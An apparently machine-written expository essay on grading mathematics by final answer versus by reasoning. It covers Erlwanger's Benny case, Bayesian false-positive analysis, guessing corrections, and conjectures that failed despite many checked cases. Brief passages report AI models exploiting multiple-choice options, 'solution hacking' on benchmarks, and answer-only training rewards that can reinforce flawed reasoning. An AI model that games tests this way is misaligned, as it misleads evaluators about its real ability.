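# Grading by Final Answer When Unsound Reasoning Can Be Right

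## Grading the answer and grading the reasoning

Teachers, examiners and AI test developers can grade a solution to a mathematics problem in two ways. Outcome grading checks only whether the final answer is correct, while process grading scores the steps, whether or not the answer is correct. Outcome grading takes far less work and the two methods agree most of the time, so schools and AI developers rely on it heavily. In a well-known case from research on mathematics teaching, the two disagreed.

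In 1972 Stanley Erlwanger, a doctoral student at the University of Illinois, began visiting a sixth-grade class that used Individually Prescribed Instruction (IPI), a course in which children worked alone and at their own pace through written exercises and tests. He had come to help pupils who were struggling, but he also talked with a twelve-year-old he called Benny, who had used IPI since second grade and was well ahead of most of the class. Benny's teacher thought him one of her best pupils. *Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (Erlwanger, 1973) describes what Erlwanger learned when Benny explained his work aloud.

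To turn a fraction into a decimal, Benny added the top number to the bottom number and put a decimal point somewhere in the sum. So 2/10 became 1.2 and 5/10 became 1.5. He also accepted 1.5 as the answer for both 4/11 and 11/4. To add decimals, he added the digits as if they were whole numbers and then counted the decimal places in the problem. Since .3 + .4 has two decimal places, he answered .07. He used the same counting rule to multiply decimals, where it is correct, so he got .35 for .7 × .5 and 3.2 for 8 × .4. A marker who saw only his multiplication answers would have had no reason to suspect that he added decimals incorrectly.

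Benny needed 80 percent to pass a test. An aide checked his answers against a key as quickly as possible and returned them directly to him, so his teacher heard of a problem only if he raised it. When he fell short, he looked for a pattern in the accepted answers and changed his own to fit, which he called "a wild goose chase". Leatham and Winiecke (2014), in *The case of the Case of Benny*, explain why being marked wrong never corrected him. Benny knew that 2/4 equals 1/2 and that the aide would mark 2/4 wrong if the key had 1/2. He concluded that his other rejected answers were also right answers in the wrong form. Grading by the key therefore passed a pupil who did not understand decimals and rejected some correct answers.

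The rules were also hard to remove. Erlwanger visited twice a week for eight weeks and tried to reteach the material, and five weeks later Benny still gave .07 for .3 + .4. Measurement unsettled him more, because his height and his friend's, 157.5 cm and 145.5 cm, came to 303.0 cm together, while his rule gave 30.30.

Erlwanger blamed a testing program that "rewards correct answers only regardless of how they were obtained". Leatham and Winiecke found 253 publications that cite his case, and a quarter of the citations use it to argue that correct answers do not imply understanding. But a case of one pupil cannot show how often flawed reasoning leads to correct answers. For better evidence of this, Imran and Bulathwela (2026) analyzed 20,964 responses from Eedi, an online mathematics platform, in *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*. Each response included an answer and an explanation. Expert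 raters judged 60 percent of the responses right with sound reasoning, 38 percent wrong, and about 2 percent right with flawed reasoning.

Right answers from bad reasoning were rare overall, but two of the fifteen questions produced 71 percent of them, so how far outcome grading misleads depends a great deal on the question. One of the two was (−8) − (−5). Some pupils reasoned that 8 minus 5 is 3 and that the answer must be negative because the question has negatives in it. This gives −3, which is correct, but the same reasoning gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the correct answer is 3. Almost no pupils reached the right answer to 2y = 24 through bad reasoning, because misunderstanding equations does not tend to produce 12.

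### Why graders mostly use answer keys

The main reason for grading only the final answer is that checking proofs takes too much work. In *Calabi-Yau at 50*, Yang-Hui He (2026) describes writing problems for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark (a fixed set of problems for comparing AI systems) run by the research group Epoch AI. Each answer had to be a single exact number of about 20 digits or more, however abstract the question. Nobody had to check a proof, which made a benchmark with hundreds of problems practical. First Proof, a project in which people do check the proofs, has ten problems in a batch. A blind guess at a 20-digit number is also almost certain to fail, though some other shortcuts remain possible.

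In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) describe their platform, MathArena, which publishes a new set of final-answer questions from recent research papers nearly every month. Each set costs about $100 in computing and takes one day of human review. A language model grades each submitted answer by comparing it with the reference answer, and its grades were correct for 99.65 percent of past responses. They describe human grading of proofs as slow and expensive, and language models that grade proofs as open to bias.

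Answer keys also leave graders little to disagree about. A survey, *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), calls answer accuracy "simple and widely comparable", which is fair. Judging steps is harder, even for simple problems. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked people to mark the first serious mistake in solutions to grade-school word problems. They discarded about a fifth of the data because some raters agreed too little with others and some problems were ambiguous.

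The most interesting argument for outcome grading is that it leaves the method open. A marking scheme lists the steps its writer expects, so a correct solution that takes an unexpected route may lose marks. For example, Yang-Hui He notes that the AI counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture, found in May 2026, used tools from algebraic number theory that specialists in the area did not usually use. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) applied the same idea to training. It rewarded its model for correct final answers without constraining the reasoning, hypothesizing that human reasoning patterns might limit what the model would explore.

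This is a good argument against rigid marking schemes but a weaker one against process grading as such, since a grader can accept any valid route. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) do this in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*. When they look for invalid shortcuts in AI solutions, they don't count a solution against the model merely because it differs from the reference. But the grader must then be able to follow an argument nobody planned for, which again adds to the work of grading.

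### What the answer leaves out

Much of mathematics consists of proofs, and a proof problem has no short answer to check against a key. Dekoninck and colleagues accept that their final-answer questions cannot measure the ability to write complete proofs, but call the scores a "strong signal" of reasoning ability. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) is more critical, arguing that tests of this kind measure question-answering because nobody examines the inferences.

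On MathArena in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol answered 91.5 percent of the final-answer questions correctly and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 answered 82.1 percent. On a separate set that required formal proofs, written in the language Lean so that a computer can check every step, Opus scored 47.2 percent and Sol 35.8 percent. The order reversed, so the answer scores were a poor guide to which model would do better at producing checked proofs. The drop in scores does not measure unsound reasoning, because the problems were different and writing Lean is a separate skill. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that Opus is simply the better programmer.

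A final answer alone also doesn't show how a solver failed. A pupil who makes one slip in the last line of a good derivation gets the same zero as a pupil who writes nonsense. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, presented all 13 of its wrong final answers on MathArena's questions as guesses. Knowing that an answer is a guess matters a lot to anyone who has to use it, but outcome grading gives no credit for saying so.

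The most important omission here is the false positive, a solution that a grader marks correct for its answer although its reasoning is unsound. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) uses the term in much the same sense for language models. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sorted the false positives of one small model into six types. In some, an error cancels out, as when the model finds x = −5 instead of x = 5 and the question asks only for |x|. In others, the model makes a convenient assumption that happens to hold, such as that a triangle is equilateral in a problem where the equilateral triangle does have the largest area. The model may also check a pattern for n = 1, 2 and 3 and declare it true for all n, or state the correct result after some confused steps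 without deriving it.

Uesato and colleagues track such cases with a separate measure, the "trace error rate", which is the share of solutions with correct final answers that contain at least one wrong step. They separate it because checking solutions against an answer key filters out bad reasoning that leads to a wrong answer, but not bad reasoning that leads to a right one.

### Correct answers, sound reasoning and reliable methods

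A correct answer, sound reasoning and a reliable method are different things, and any one can occur without the other two. But it is easy to assume that a correct answer came from sound reasoning, and then that the method can be trusted. Correctness concerns a single result. Reasoning is sound when each step of a single argument follows from what came before and the steps together establish the answer. A method is reliable when it gives right answers on nearly all the cases to which people apply it, whether or not anyone can prove why.

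Unsound reasoning can produce a correct answer. In an example from Mang and colleagues, someone reduces 16/64 by striking out the two sixes and gets 1/4, which is right. Striking out the twos in 12/24 also gives 1/4, but the correct answer is 1/2.

Steps that establish an answer cannot establish a false one, but a solver can reason soundly about the wrong question. Suppose a pupil is asked whether 347 is prime, misreads it as 341, happens to try dividing by 11, and finds that 341 = 11 × 31. This proves that 341 is not prime, but the pupil's answer is wrong because 347 is prime. Trying a single divisor is also not a reliable way to test whether a number is prime.

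A method can also be reliable when its argument is unsound and its answer is wrong, as the number 341 illustrates. If n is an odd prime, dividing 2^(n − 1) by n always leaves a remainder of 1. An odd number n that leaves this remainder is almost always prime, but not always. *Strengthening the Baillie-PSW Primality Test* (Baillie, Fiori and Wagstaff, 2020) gives counts that imply that only about one in 3.6 billion of the odd numbers below 2^64 (about 1.8 × 10^19) that leave a remainder of 1 is not prime. The smallest exception is 341. Since 2^10 = 1024 = 3 × 341 + 1, the number 2^10 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 341. Its 34th power, 2^340, therefore does too, so anyone who relies on this test will wrongly conclude that 341 is prime.

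The Baillie-PSW test is better and has no known failures, but nobody can prove that it always works. It puts a number through a stricter version of the check above and then through a second check based on Lucas sequences, in which each term is a fixed combination of the two before it (the Fibonacci numbers are one example). The non-primes that pass one check tend to be of a different kind from those that pass the other. An exhaustive search found that 118,968,378 non-primes below 2^64 pass the simple remainder test and that none of them passes the Lucas check, so the Baillie-PSW test is always right for numbers below 2^64.

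For larger numbers, the only evidence that the test works is its track record. Mathematica, Maple and SageMath all use some version of it to find large primes, and so do programs that choose primes for encryption. A $620 reward for a failure, meaning a non-prime that passes, has gone unclaimed for decades, and MathWorld's *Baillie-PSW Primality Test* records that nobody knew of one as of October 2026. Yet Baillie and colleagues also set out a heuristic argument (one that gives a reason to expect a result without proving it), due to the number theorist Carl Pomerance, that infinitely many non-primes pass even a strengthened version. Failures could be infinite in number but so rare that no one ever finds one. In practice there is hardly a better way to check whether a large number is prime, but passing the test does not prove that it is.

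Outcome grading directly measures whether answers are correct. A long run of correct answers on varied problems is evidence that a method is reliable. Inferring that the reasoning is also sound is more doubtful, and the inference is weaker the more easily unsound reasoning could have produced the same answers.

### How a language model answers a mathematics problem

A language model is a program that continues a text. It computes probabilities for the next word or piece of a word from the text so far, picks one, adds it and repeats. Given a mathematics problem, current models usually write out some working, called the chain of thought, before the final answer. DeepSeek-AI had its model put the answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that a simple program could find it and compare it with the known answer. Many models also run code while working on a problem, and Dekoninck and colleagues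 now give every model they test access to Python and the algebra system SageMath. A chain of thought looks like a pupil's working, and a grader can mark it the same way. But the model produces it as it does any other text, which does not guarantee that each line follows from the last or that the answer depends on the lines above it.

The same answer check can produce a score in a test or a reward in training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first version of DeepSeek's model, wrote 16 solutions to each training question. A program scored them for a correct answer and the required layout, and the training algorithm made solutions like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

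DeepSeek thus used outcome grading both to train its model and to measure the gain. The model got far more answers right, but the scores don't separate sound solutions from false positives. A false positive in a test inflates the score, while one in training earns a reward, which may lead the model to produce more false positives.

Whether this is a serious problem depends on what a grader can infer about the reasoning from the answer and how much work it takes to check the reasoning itself.

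## How much a correct answer tells us about the reasoning

A correct answer is good evidence of sound reasoning if unsound reasoning would rarely have produced it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, makes this exact. Let s be the share of solvers who reason soundly about a problem, a the chance that a sound solver gives the right answer, and b the chance that an unsound solver does. The chance a is usually a little below 1, because a sound solver may still misread the question or miscopy the result.

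Suppose 1,000 people answer a four-option question, with s = 0.3 and a = 0.95. Then 300 of them reason soundly, and 285 of those get the right answer. If the other 700 guess at random, b is 0.25 and 175 of them get it right. That makes 460 right answers, of which 285, or 62 percent, came from sound reasoning. Outcome grading gives all 460 full marks, and 175 of them are false positives.

In general, a share sa of all solvers are sound and right, and a share (1 − s)b are unsound and right. The probability that a right answer came from sound reasoning is the first share divided by the sum of both:

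P(sound | right) = sa / (sa + (1 − s)b)

| Problem | s | a | b | P(sound \| right) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four options, blind guessing | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 62% |
| A whole number from 1 to 1,000, blind guessing | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.001 | 99.8% |
| A whole number from 1 to 1,000, informed guessing | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 67% |
| A hard problem, informed guessing | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 33% |

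Asking for a number instead of offering options makes blind guessing almost useless. But a solver who can narrow the thousand possible numbers down to five likely ones has a one in five chance of guessing correctly, and the probability falls back to 67 percent. So b depends more on how many answers look plausible to someone who can't solve the problem than on how many are possible.

On the hard problem, unsound solvers succeed only a tenth of the time, but there are so many of them that two out of three right answers are false positives. A right answer is therefore the weakest evidence of sound reasoning where problems are hardest, unless b falls along with s. To be 95 percent sure that a right answer came from sound reasoning, a grader needs b to be below about 1 in 47 when s is 0.3, and below about 1 in 380 when s is 0.05. Difficulty alone doesn't bring b down that far, since a very hard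 problem can still have an easily guessed answer like 0 or 2.

Evidence from both ends of the range fits this. In Imran and Bulathwela's data from school mathematics, about 97 percent of the right answers came from sound reasoning. Ren and colleagues studied "solution hacking" in AI models, their term for reaching a correct answer by a shortcut that replaces the step the problem was meant to test. They found that it rose from 2.2 percent on common problems to 37.4 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions.

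A grader who sees only answers can't work out s or b. In the four-option example, 46 percent of the answers were right. The same result would occur if 48 percent of solvers reasoned soundly and nobody else got the answer, and every right answer would then come from sound reasoning. To tell these cases apart, someone has to read at least a sample of the solutions, as Imran and Bulathwela's raters did.

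### A false rule that is sometimes right

If a solver consistently applies a false rule, as Benny did, b depends on which questions the examiner picks. The rule "cancel the shared digit", which turns 16/64 into 1/4, is simple enough to work out completely.

If a fraction's numerator has the digits x and y and its denominator has the digits y and z, none of them zero, its value is (10x + y)/(10y + z). The false rule gives x/z. There are 360 such fractions below 1. If x is less than y, the fraction is always below 1, and there are 36 pairs of x and y with nine choices of z each, or 324 fractions. If x equals y, z must be larger than both, which gives 36 more. If x is greater than y, the fraction is always above 1.

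The rule is right when (10x + y)z = x(10y + z). Saha, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Characterising Solutions of Anomalous Cancellation*, write this condition as 1/x + 9/y = 10/z. For finding the solutions by hand, another arrangement is more convenient:

10x(y − z) = z(y − x)

If x = y, the right side is zero, so z = y and the fraction equals 1. The remaining fractions have x less than y. The left side is a multiple of 10, so z(y − x) must be one too. Both z and y − x lie between 1 and 9, where the only multiple of 5 is 5, so one of them must be 5.

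- If z = 5, the equation becomes y = 9x/(2x − 1). With x less than y, this gives a whole number only for x = 1 (y = 9) and x = 2 (y = 6). The fractions are 19/95 and 26/65.
- If y − x = 5, the equation becomes z = 2x(x + 5)/(2x + 1), and x can be at most 4. The values of z for x = 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 4, 28/5, 48/7 and 8. Only the first and last are whole numbers, and they give 16/64 and 49/98.

So the rule is right for four of the 360 fractions, or about 1.1 percent. Suppose 30 percent of a class reduce fractions properly, with a = 0.95 as before, and everyone else cancels digits. If the examiner picks one of the 360 fractions at random, b is 1/90 and there is a 97 percent probability that a right answer came from sound reasoning. If the examiner picks one of the four, b is 1 and the probability is 29 percent. That is slightly lower than the 30 percent before the examiner saw the answer, because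 pupils who reason soundly sometimes make mistakes and the false rule never fails on these four fractions.

A longer test doesn't necessarily help. Saha and colleagues prove that repeating the shared digit in the right way turns any solution into a longer one, and ProofWiki's *Anomalous Cancellation on 2-Digit Numbers/Examples* lists the resulting families, such as 16/64 = 166/664 = 1666/6664. An examiner could therefore write a test of any length on which a student using the false rule gets full marks. The rule does even worse in prime bases, such as base 7, where Saha and colleagues show that it never works except in trivial cases.

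In *Discouraging "Proof By Example"*, Mitchell (1990), an economics lecturer, describes telling a class that matching digits in a fraction can be cancelled, calling this a "theorem", and "proving" it with one true example after another. Mitchell had chosen the examples because the rule worked on them. A computer search had found 149 suitable ratios of three-digit numbers with no repeated digits apart from the pair that cancels. Mitchell reports that students almost stopped offering examples as proofs for the rest of the semester.

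### When more questions help

Several right answers can be much stronger evidence of sound reasoning than one. Before any answer, the odds that a solver is sound are s to 1 − s, and each right answer multiplies them by a/b if the answers are independent. On the hard problem above, the odds start at 1 to 19 and a/b is 9.5. If a solver is sound on every question or on none, one right answer raises the probability of soundness from 5 to 33 percent, a second raises it to 83 percent and a third to 98 percent.

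Independence here means that an unsound solver who got the first question right is no more likely than other unsound solvers to get the next one right. This is plausible for blind guesses but not for a false rule. Suppose the tenth of unsound solvers who got the first question right use a method that happens to work on every question of this kind. They will all get a perfect score on a ten-question test, while a sound solver with a 95 percent chance on each question will get one only 60 percent of the time. The probability that a perfect score came from sound reasoning is then 24 percent, lower than the 33 percent after a single correct answer.

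More questions help expose an unsound method only if it fails on some of them, and if its failure on one question doesn't depend on its failure on the others. Twenty more subtractions like (−8) − (−5) would not expose the pupils in Imran and Bulathwela's data who used a false rule to get that one right.

Test designers know a version of this problem. Their statistical models usually assume that, among people of equal ability, getting one question right doesn't change the chance of getting another right. In *The Three-Parameter Model*, de Ayala (2022) explains that questions about the same reading passage or figure may break this assumption. When they do, the test looks more informative than it is.

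### Correcting for guessing

Educational testers had to deal with lucky answers as soon as multiple-choice tests became common. One early remedy was to subtract the points that guessing should have earned. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, sets out the reasoning. Assume that an examinee either knows the answer or picks at random from C options. Random picks succeed once in C tries, so on average there is one lucky success for every C − 1 failures. An examinee with R right answers and W wrong ones therefore gets

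corrected score = R − W/(C − 1)

Blank answers count as neither right nor wrong. Suppose an examinee gets 25 questions right, gets 12 wrong and leaves 13 blank on a 50-question test with five options per question. If the 12 wrong answers came from blind guessing, the examinee presumably made 15 guesses and got three right by chance. The formula subtracts those three from 25, for a corrected score of 22. Someone who guesses at all 40 questions of a four-option test can expect 10 right and 30 wrong, for a corrected score of zero.

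But b is often not 1/C. In another of Frary's examples, an examinee can't answer 15 four-option questions but can rule out one wrong option on each. Guessing among the remaining three gives 5 right and 10 wrong on average, so the examinee keeps 1⅔ points after the correction. Test instructions therefore usually advise people to guess if they can eliminate an option, and to leave a question blank only if they have no idea. An examinee who firmly believes a wrong answer, however, does worse than chance and loses points.

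The correction also can't identify which right answers were lucky. It subtracts the average gain from guessing, so an examinee whose guesses are luckier than average keeps the extra points. If nobody leaves anything blank, corrected scores rank everyone the same way as a plain count of right answers. Frary calls the name "correction for guessing" a misnomer and reports that studies have generally found only minimal benefits or harms. He thinks the method is worth considering for very difficult tests with a low pass mark, where many people can't rule out even one option. Even with the correction, a lucky guesser can pass such a test.

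A later approach, the three-parameter model, estimates the effect of guessing from the data. It is a standard tool for analyzing multiple-choice tests and gives each question its own guessing parameter, g. De Ayala builds the model from two cases. With probability p, the examinee's ability is enough to answer the question. Otherwise, the examinee guesses correctly with probability g. The total chance of a right answer is p + (1 − p)g, which is the denominator of the Bayes formula with s = p, a = 1 and b = g.

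The probability p rises with ability along an S-shaped curve:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.7k(θ − d)))

Here θ is the examinee's ability, d is the question's difficulty and k measures how sharply the question separates stronger examinees from weaker ones. *Comparison of 1-, 2-, and 3-Parameter IRT Models* (Harris, 1989) works through a fairly hard question with g = 0.12, d = 1.21 and k = 1.12, on an ability scale with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An examinee at θ = 1 has a 47 percent chance of answering correctly. Since p is 40 percent, about 85 percent of these correct answers come from ability. At θ = −1, p is only 1.5 percent and the chance of a correct answer is 13 percent, so only about 11 percent come from ability. A correct answer to this question is therefore good evidence of ability in a strong examinee but poor evidence in a weak one.

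Even so, g is not quite a measure of guessing. De Ayala notes that estimates of g are usually below 1/C, because some wrong options attract people who don't know the answer. The model also gives everyone the same g, whatever their ability, and doesn't separately account for misconceptions that happen to lead to the right option.

Han (2012) gives an example of such a misconception in *Fixing the c Parameter in the Three-Parameter Logistic Model*. A pupil who thinks that 1 is prime is asked how many primes there are below 20. The answer is 8, but the pupil counts 9. If 9 is among the options, the pupil chooses it and is wrong. If the options are 0, 1, 8, 20 and 190, the pupil can't choose 9, so they rule out the absurd options and choose 8. Changing the options raises this pupil's chance of a right answer from about zero to about one. Han proposes fixing the guessing parameter at 1/C and counting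 this kind of elimination as problem solving. That is reasonable for a model of test scores, but the pupil who chooses 8 still thinks that 1 is prime.

AI models also use the options. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) compared models' multiple-choice scores with the scores they would get if they answered the same questions without options and guessed at random whenever they failed. Large models that could reason after seeing the options tended to score significantly higher than this baseline. A correction based on 1/C would be too small for these models.

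### Answers that certify themselves

For some problems, we can verify the answer without knowing how the solver reasoned. If someone claims that 341 = 11 × 31, multiplying the two numbers proves the claim, even if the factors came from a lucky guess.

An explicit counterexample works the same way. Leonhard Euler conjectured in the eighteenth century that it takes at least five positive fifth powers to add up to another fifth power. A computer search in the 1960s found four:

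27^5 + 84^5 + 110^5 + 133^5 = 144^5

Euler's sum of powers conjecture is false because 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. Both sides equal 61,917,364,224, so a reader can check the result without trusting the program that found it. The search also needed no theory of why such numbers should exist. Checking can catch errors too. Hayes (2014), in *Four Fifths = A Fifth*, came across a misprinted version of this equation in a 1970 paper on the use of computers in mathematics. An odd number of the terms on one side were odd, so their sum was odd. Any power of 144 is even, so the printed equation had to be wrong.

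An answer can be trustworthy without showing that the solver has the skill being tested. Ren and colleagues discuss a problem that gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes whose product it is. An AI model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied runs of six primes until a product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as solution hacking, because a numerical search replaced the number theory that the problem was meant to test. But a number has only one prime factorization, so once the six numbers are confirmed to be prime and their product matches, no other answer is possible. The solution is therefore hard to fault, but the problem failed as a test of number theory because a solver could get the answer without using much of it.

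A quick check may also establish only part of an answer. Substituting x = 1 into x³ = x shows that 1 is a solution, but a solver who stops there has missed 0 and −1. Ren and colleagues similarly accept trial and error when the check is conclusive and reject it when other candidates remain. Claims that something doesn't exist are even harder to check. Multiplying a pair of factors proves that 341 is not prime, but a reader told only that 347 is prime has to repeat the search for factors, find a proof or trust the method that produced the answer.

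## Mathematical claims inferred from many checked cases

A single exception makes a claim about every whole number false, and nobody can check every whole number. Mathematicians have still believed many such claims, mainly because the claims held in every case anyone had tried. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) distinguishes this kind of inference from arguments that give a reason why a result should hold. Even a thousand checked cases are weak evidence for a claim if a false claim would have passed them too, just as right answers on a test are weak evidence of sound reasoning if unsound reasoning would have produced the same answers.

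### Fermat's five primes

Pierre de Fermat believed that every number of the form F_n = 2^(2^n) + 1 is prime. The first five (3, 5, 17, 257 and 65,537) are prime, but in 1732 Euler found that the sixth, F_5 = 4,294,967,297, equals 641 × 6,700,417.

We can confirm the factor 641 without long division. Since 641 = 5 × 2^7 + 1, the number 5 × 2^7 is equivalent to −1 when we keep only remainders on division by 641. Its fourth power, 5^4 × 2^28, is then equivalent to 1. But 641 is also 5^4 + 2^4, so we can replace 5^4 with −2^4. That makes −2^32 equivalent to 1, so 2^32 + 1 is a multiple of 641.

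Fermat's guess fails for all 28 numbers from F_5 to F_32, which are composite. The remainder test that 341 passes would not have revealed his error, because every Fermat number passes it, prime or not.

The number theorist Richard Guy jokingly called the trap of generalizing from small cases the "strong law of small numbers", which he stated as "There aren't enough small numbers to meet the many demands made of them." Small numbers turn up in so many patterns that some agree by coincidence. One of Guy's examples is the guess that 2^p − 1 is prime whenever p is. This holds for p = 2, 3, 5 and 7 but fails for p = 11, because 2^11 − 1 = 2,047 = 23 × 89.

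Another well-known case comes from marking points on a circle and joining every pair with a straight line. If no three lines cross at the same place, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points divide the circle into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions, but 6 points divide it into 31. The number of regions for n points is the sum of the first five entries in the nth row of Pascal's triangle, and a whole row always adds up to a power of 2. The first five rows have at most five entries, so the sum includes the whole row. The sixth row is 1, 5, 10, 10, 5, 1, and leaving out the final 1 gives 31 instead of 32.

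### Primes and the logarithmic integral

Checking far more cases did not prevent a similar failure in a claim about the number of primes. Carl Friedrich Gauss noticed that primes near a large number t occur with density about 1/ln t, so he estimated π(x), the number of primes up to x, by the logarithmic integral li(x), the area under the curve 1/ln t up to x. The estimate always seemed slightly too high. Gauss checked this up to 3,000,000, and *New bounds in R.S. Lehman's estimates for the difference π(x) − li(x)* (Revers, 2025) reports that later computations have confirmed it for every x up to 10^19. But J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that π(x) rises above li(x) and falls below it again infinitely often.

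Bernhard Riemann's work of 1859 explains why the estimate is usually too high. What li(x) really approximates is a count that includes powers of primes, with each square of a prime counting as a half, each cube as a third, and so on:

π(x) + ½π(√x) + ⅓π(x^(1/3)) + … ≈ li(x)

The squares contribute about ½li(√x), so li(x) overestimates the number of primes by roughly that amount. *Prime Number Races* (Granville and Martin, 2004) compares the two estimates with actual counts. A positive number in the last two columns means the estimate is too high.

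| x | Primes up to x | Error of li(x) | Error of li(x) − ½li(√x) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^8 | 5,761,455 | 753 | 131 |
| 10^10 | 455,052,511 | 3,103 | −1,711 |
| 10^16 | 279,238,341,033,925 | 3,214,631 | 333,527 |
| 10^19 | 234,057,667,276,344,607 | 99,877,774 | 23,937,697 |
| 10^22 | 201,467,286,689,315,906,290 | 1,932,355,207 | −126,677,992 |

At the fifteen powers of ten from 10^8 to 10^22, the error of li(x) is always positive. After the correction, it is positive at four and negative at eleven. The number of primes therefore fluctuates in both directions, but at these sizes the fluctuations are smaller than the correction term, so they never change the sign of the original error.

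To see why a crossing takes so long, we need the size of the fluctuations. For large x, Granville and Martin give

(li(x) − π(x)) / (√x / ln x) ≈ 1 + 2 Σ sin(γ ln x)/γ

The 1 comes from the squares of primes, since ½li(√x) is about √x/ln x. The numbers γ come from the Riemann zeta function, which is defined by the series 1/1^s + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … and then extended to other complex values of s. The function equals zero at infinitely many points ½ + iγ, and each positive γ adds a wave to the sum over γ.

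For π(x) to overtake li(x), the waves must add up to less than −1. The smallest γ is about 14.13, so the largest wave reaches only 2/14.13, or about 0.14, in either direction. Even if the largest waves all reached their lowest points together, it would take 21 of them to get below −1. The waves depend on ln x, so the largest one completes a cycle only when x grows by 56 percent, and checking ten quintillion numbers covers fewer than 100 of its cycles. Most of those checks add almost no new evidence, because neighboring values of x are at nearly the same point in every important wave.

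Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak calculated how rare the exceptions are, weighting each x by 1/x so that every power of ten counts equally. On this measure, π(x) is ahead only about 0.00000026 of the time. *The centre of mass of the primes* (2026) lists the two assumptions behind this figure: the Riemann hypothesis, and that no linear relations with whole-number coefficients hold among the γ. The Riemann hypothesis was proved in November 2026, so only the second assumption remains unproved.

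Littlewood's proof did not show where a crossing occurs. In 1933 Stanley Skewes showed, assuming the Riemann hypothesis, that one must occur below 10^(10^(10^34)), a bound now known as Skewes's number. In 1955 he gave a bound of 10^(10^(10^964)) without that assumption. The 2026 proof makes the smaller bound unconditional, but R. S. Lehman had already improved on both in 1966. Lehman averaged the difference π(x) − li(x) over a short interval and computed the average from the zeros of the zeta function. If the average is positive, π(x) must exceed li(x) somewhere in the interval.

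With this method and a million zeros, Carter Bays and Richard Hudson found a crossing near 1.398 × 10^316, which is still the lowest known. Revers proves that π(x) exceeds li(x) for more than 4.6 × 10^154 consecutive whole numbers near there. He also lists 13 places where an earlier crossing might occur, starting near 4.5 × 10^41, though his approximate calculation falls just short of a crossing at each one.

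### Pólya's conjecture

Pólya's conjecture failed for a similar reason. It concerns how many prime factors each number has, counting repeats, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. In 1919 George Pólya considered the possibility that, for every x ≥ 2, the numbers up to x with an even count do not outnumber those with an odd count. If true, this would have implied the Riemann hypothesis. Calculations up to x = 1,500 supported it, according to *The Distribution of Weighted Sums of the Liouville Function and Pólya's Conjecture* (2011).

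Here too the difference has a steady part, which favors the odd counts by about 0.68√x, and waves that come from the zeros of the zeta function. A. E. Ingham showed that the conjecture could hold only if the γ satisfied exact linear relations of the kind that Rubinstein and Sarnak assume do not exist. Without such relations, enough of the waves eventually line up to outweigh the steady part. Mathematicians therefore had good reason to doubt the conjecture before C. B. Haselgrove disproved it in 1958. Minoru Tanaka later found the smallest counterexample, 906,150,257, which is about 600,000 times the largest number checked in the original calculations.

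### The Borwein integrals

It is hard to predict where the two claims about primes first fail, but we can work out the first failure exactly for a family of integrals that David and Jonathan Borwein published in 2001. The integral of sinc(x), defined as sin(x)/x, from 0 to infinity is π/2. It stays exactly π/2 when the integrand is multiplied by sinc(x/3), and then in turn by sinc(x/5), sinc(x/7), sinc(x/9), sinc(x/11) and sinc(x/13). After these seven equal integrals, the factor sinc(x/15) reduces the value by a fraction of about 1.47 × 10^−11. *Integration by differentiation* (2016) derives this figure. To ten decimal places, the eighth integral still matches π/2.

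The usual explanation uses Fourier analysis, as *An approach to Borwein integrals* (2024) notes, but we can express the same idea with probability. For each factor after the first, we pick a random number, the first between −1/3 and 1/3, the next between −1/5 and 1/5, and so on, and call their sum S. The average of cos(tx) over t from −1/k to 1/k is sinc(x/k), so the product of the later factors is the average of cos(Sx). The integral of sinc(x)cos(Sx) from 0 to infinity is π/2 if S lies between −1 and 1, and zero if it lies outside that range. The whole integral is therefore π/2 times the probability that S lies between −1 and 1.

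With factors up to 13, the largest possible S is

1/3 + 1/5 + 1/7 + 1/9 + 1/11 + 1/13 ≈ 0.955

so the probability is exactly 1. Adding 1/15 raises the maximum to about 1.0218, the first time it exceeds 1. But S passes 1 only if all seven random numbers are very close to their maximums. The chance of this, doubled to include sums below −1, is

2 × (0.0218^7 / 7!) × (3 × 5 × 7 × 9 × 11 × 13 × 15) / 2^7 ≈ 1.47 × 10^−11

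which is the missing fraction.

*More remarkable sinc integrals and sums* (2014) gives related patterns that last much longer, holding up to n = 3,090 and n = 168,802 before they break. *Fun With Very Large Numbers* (2011) constructs one that holds for more cases than the larger of Skewes's two bounds before it fails. So no fixed number of successful checks can be enough for every pattern.

### Patterns that turned out to be true

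Many patterns that people believed because of checked cases did turn out to be true. Gauss's prime counts also suggested that the ratio of π(x) to li(x) approaches 1, which Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin proved in 1896. Much the same data led people to believe, wrongly, that li(x) is always greater than π(x). That belief depends on the sign of the error in li(x), which hardly affects the ratio. At 10^22 the error is about one part in 100 billion, so changing its sign would make no noticeable difference to the ratio.

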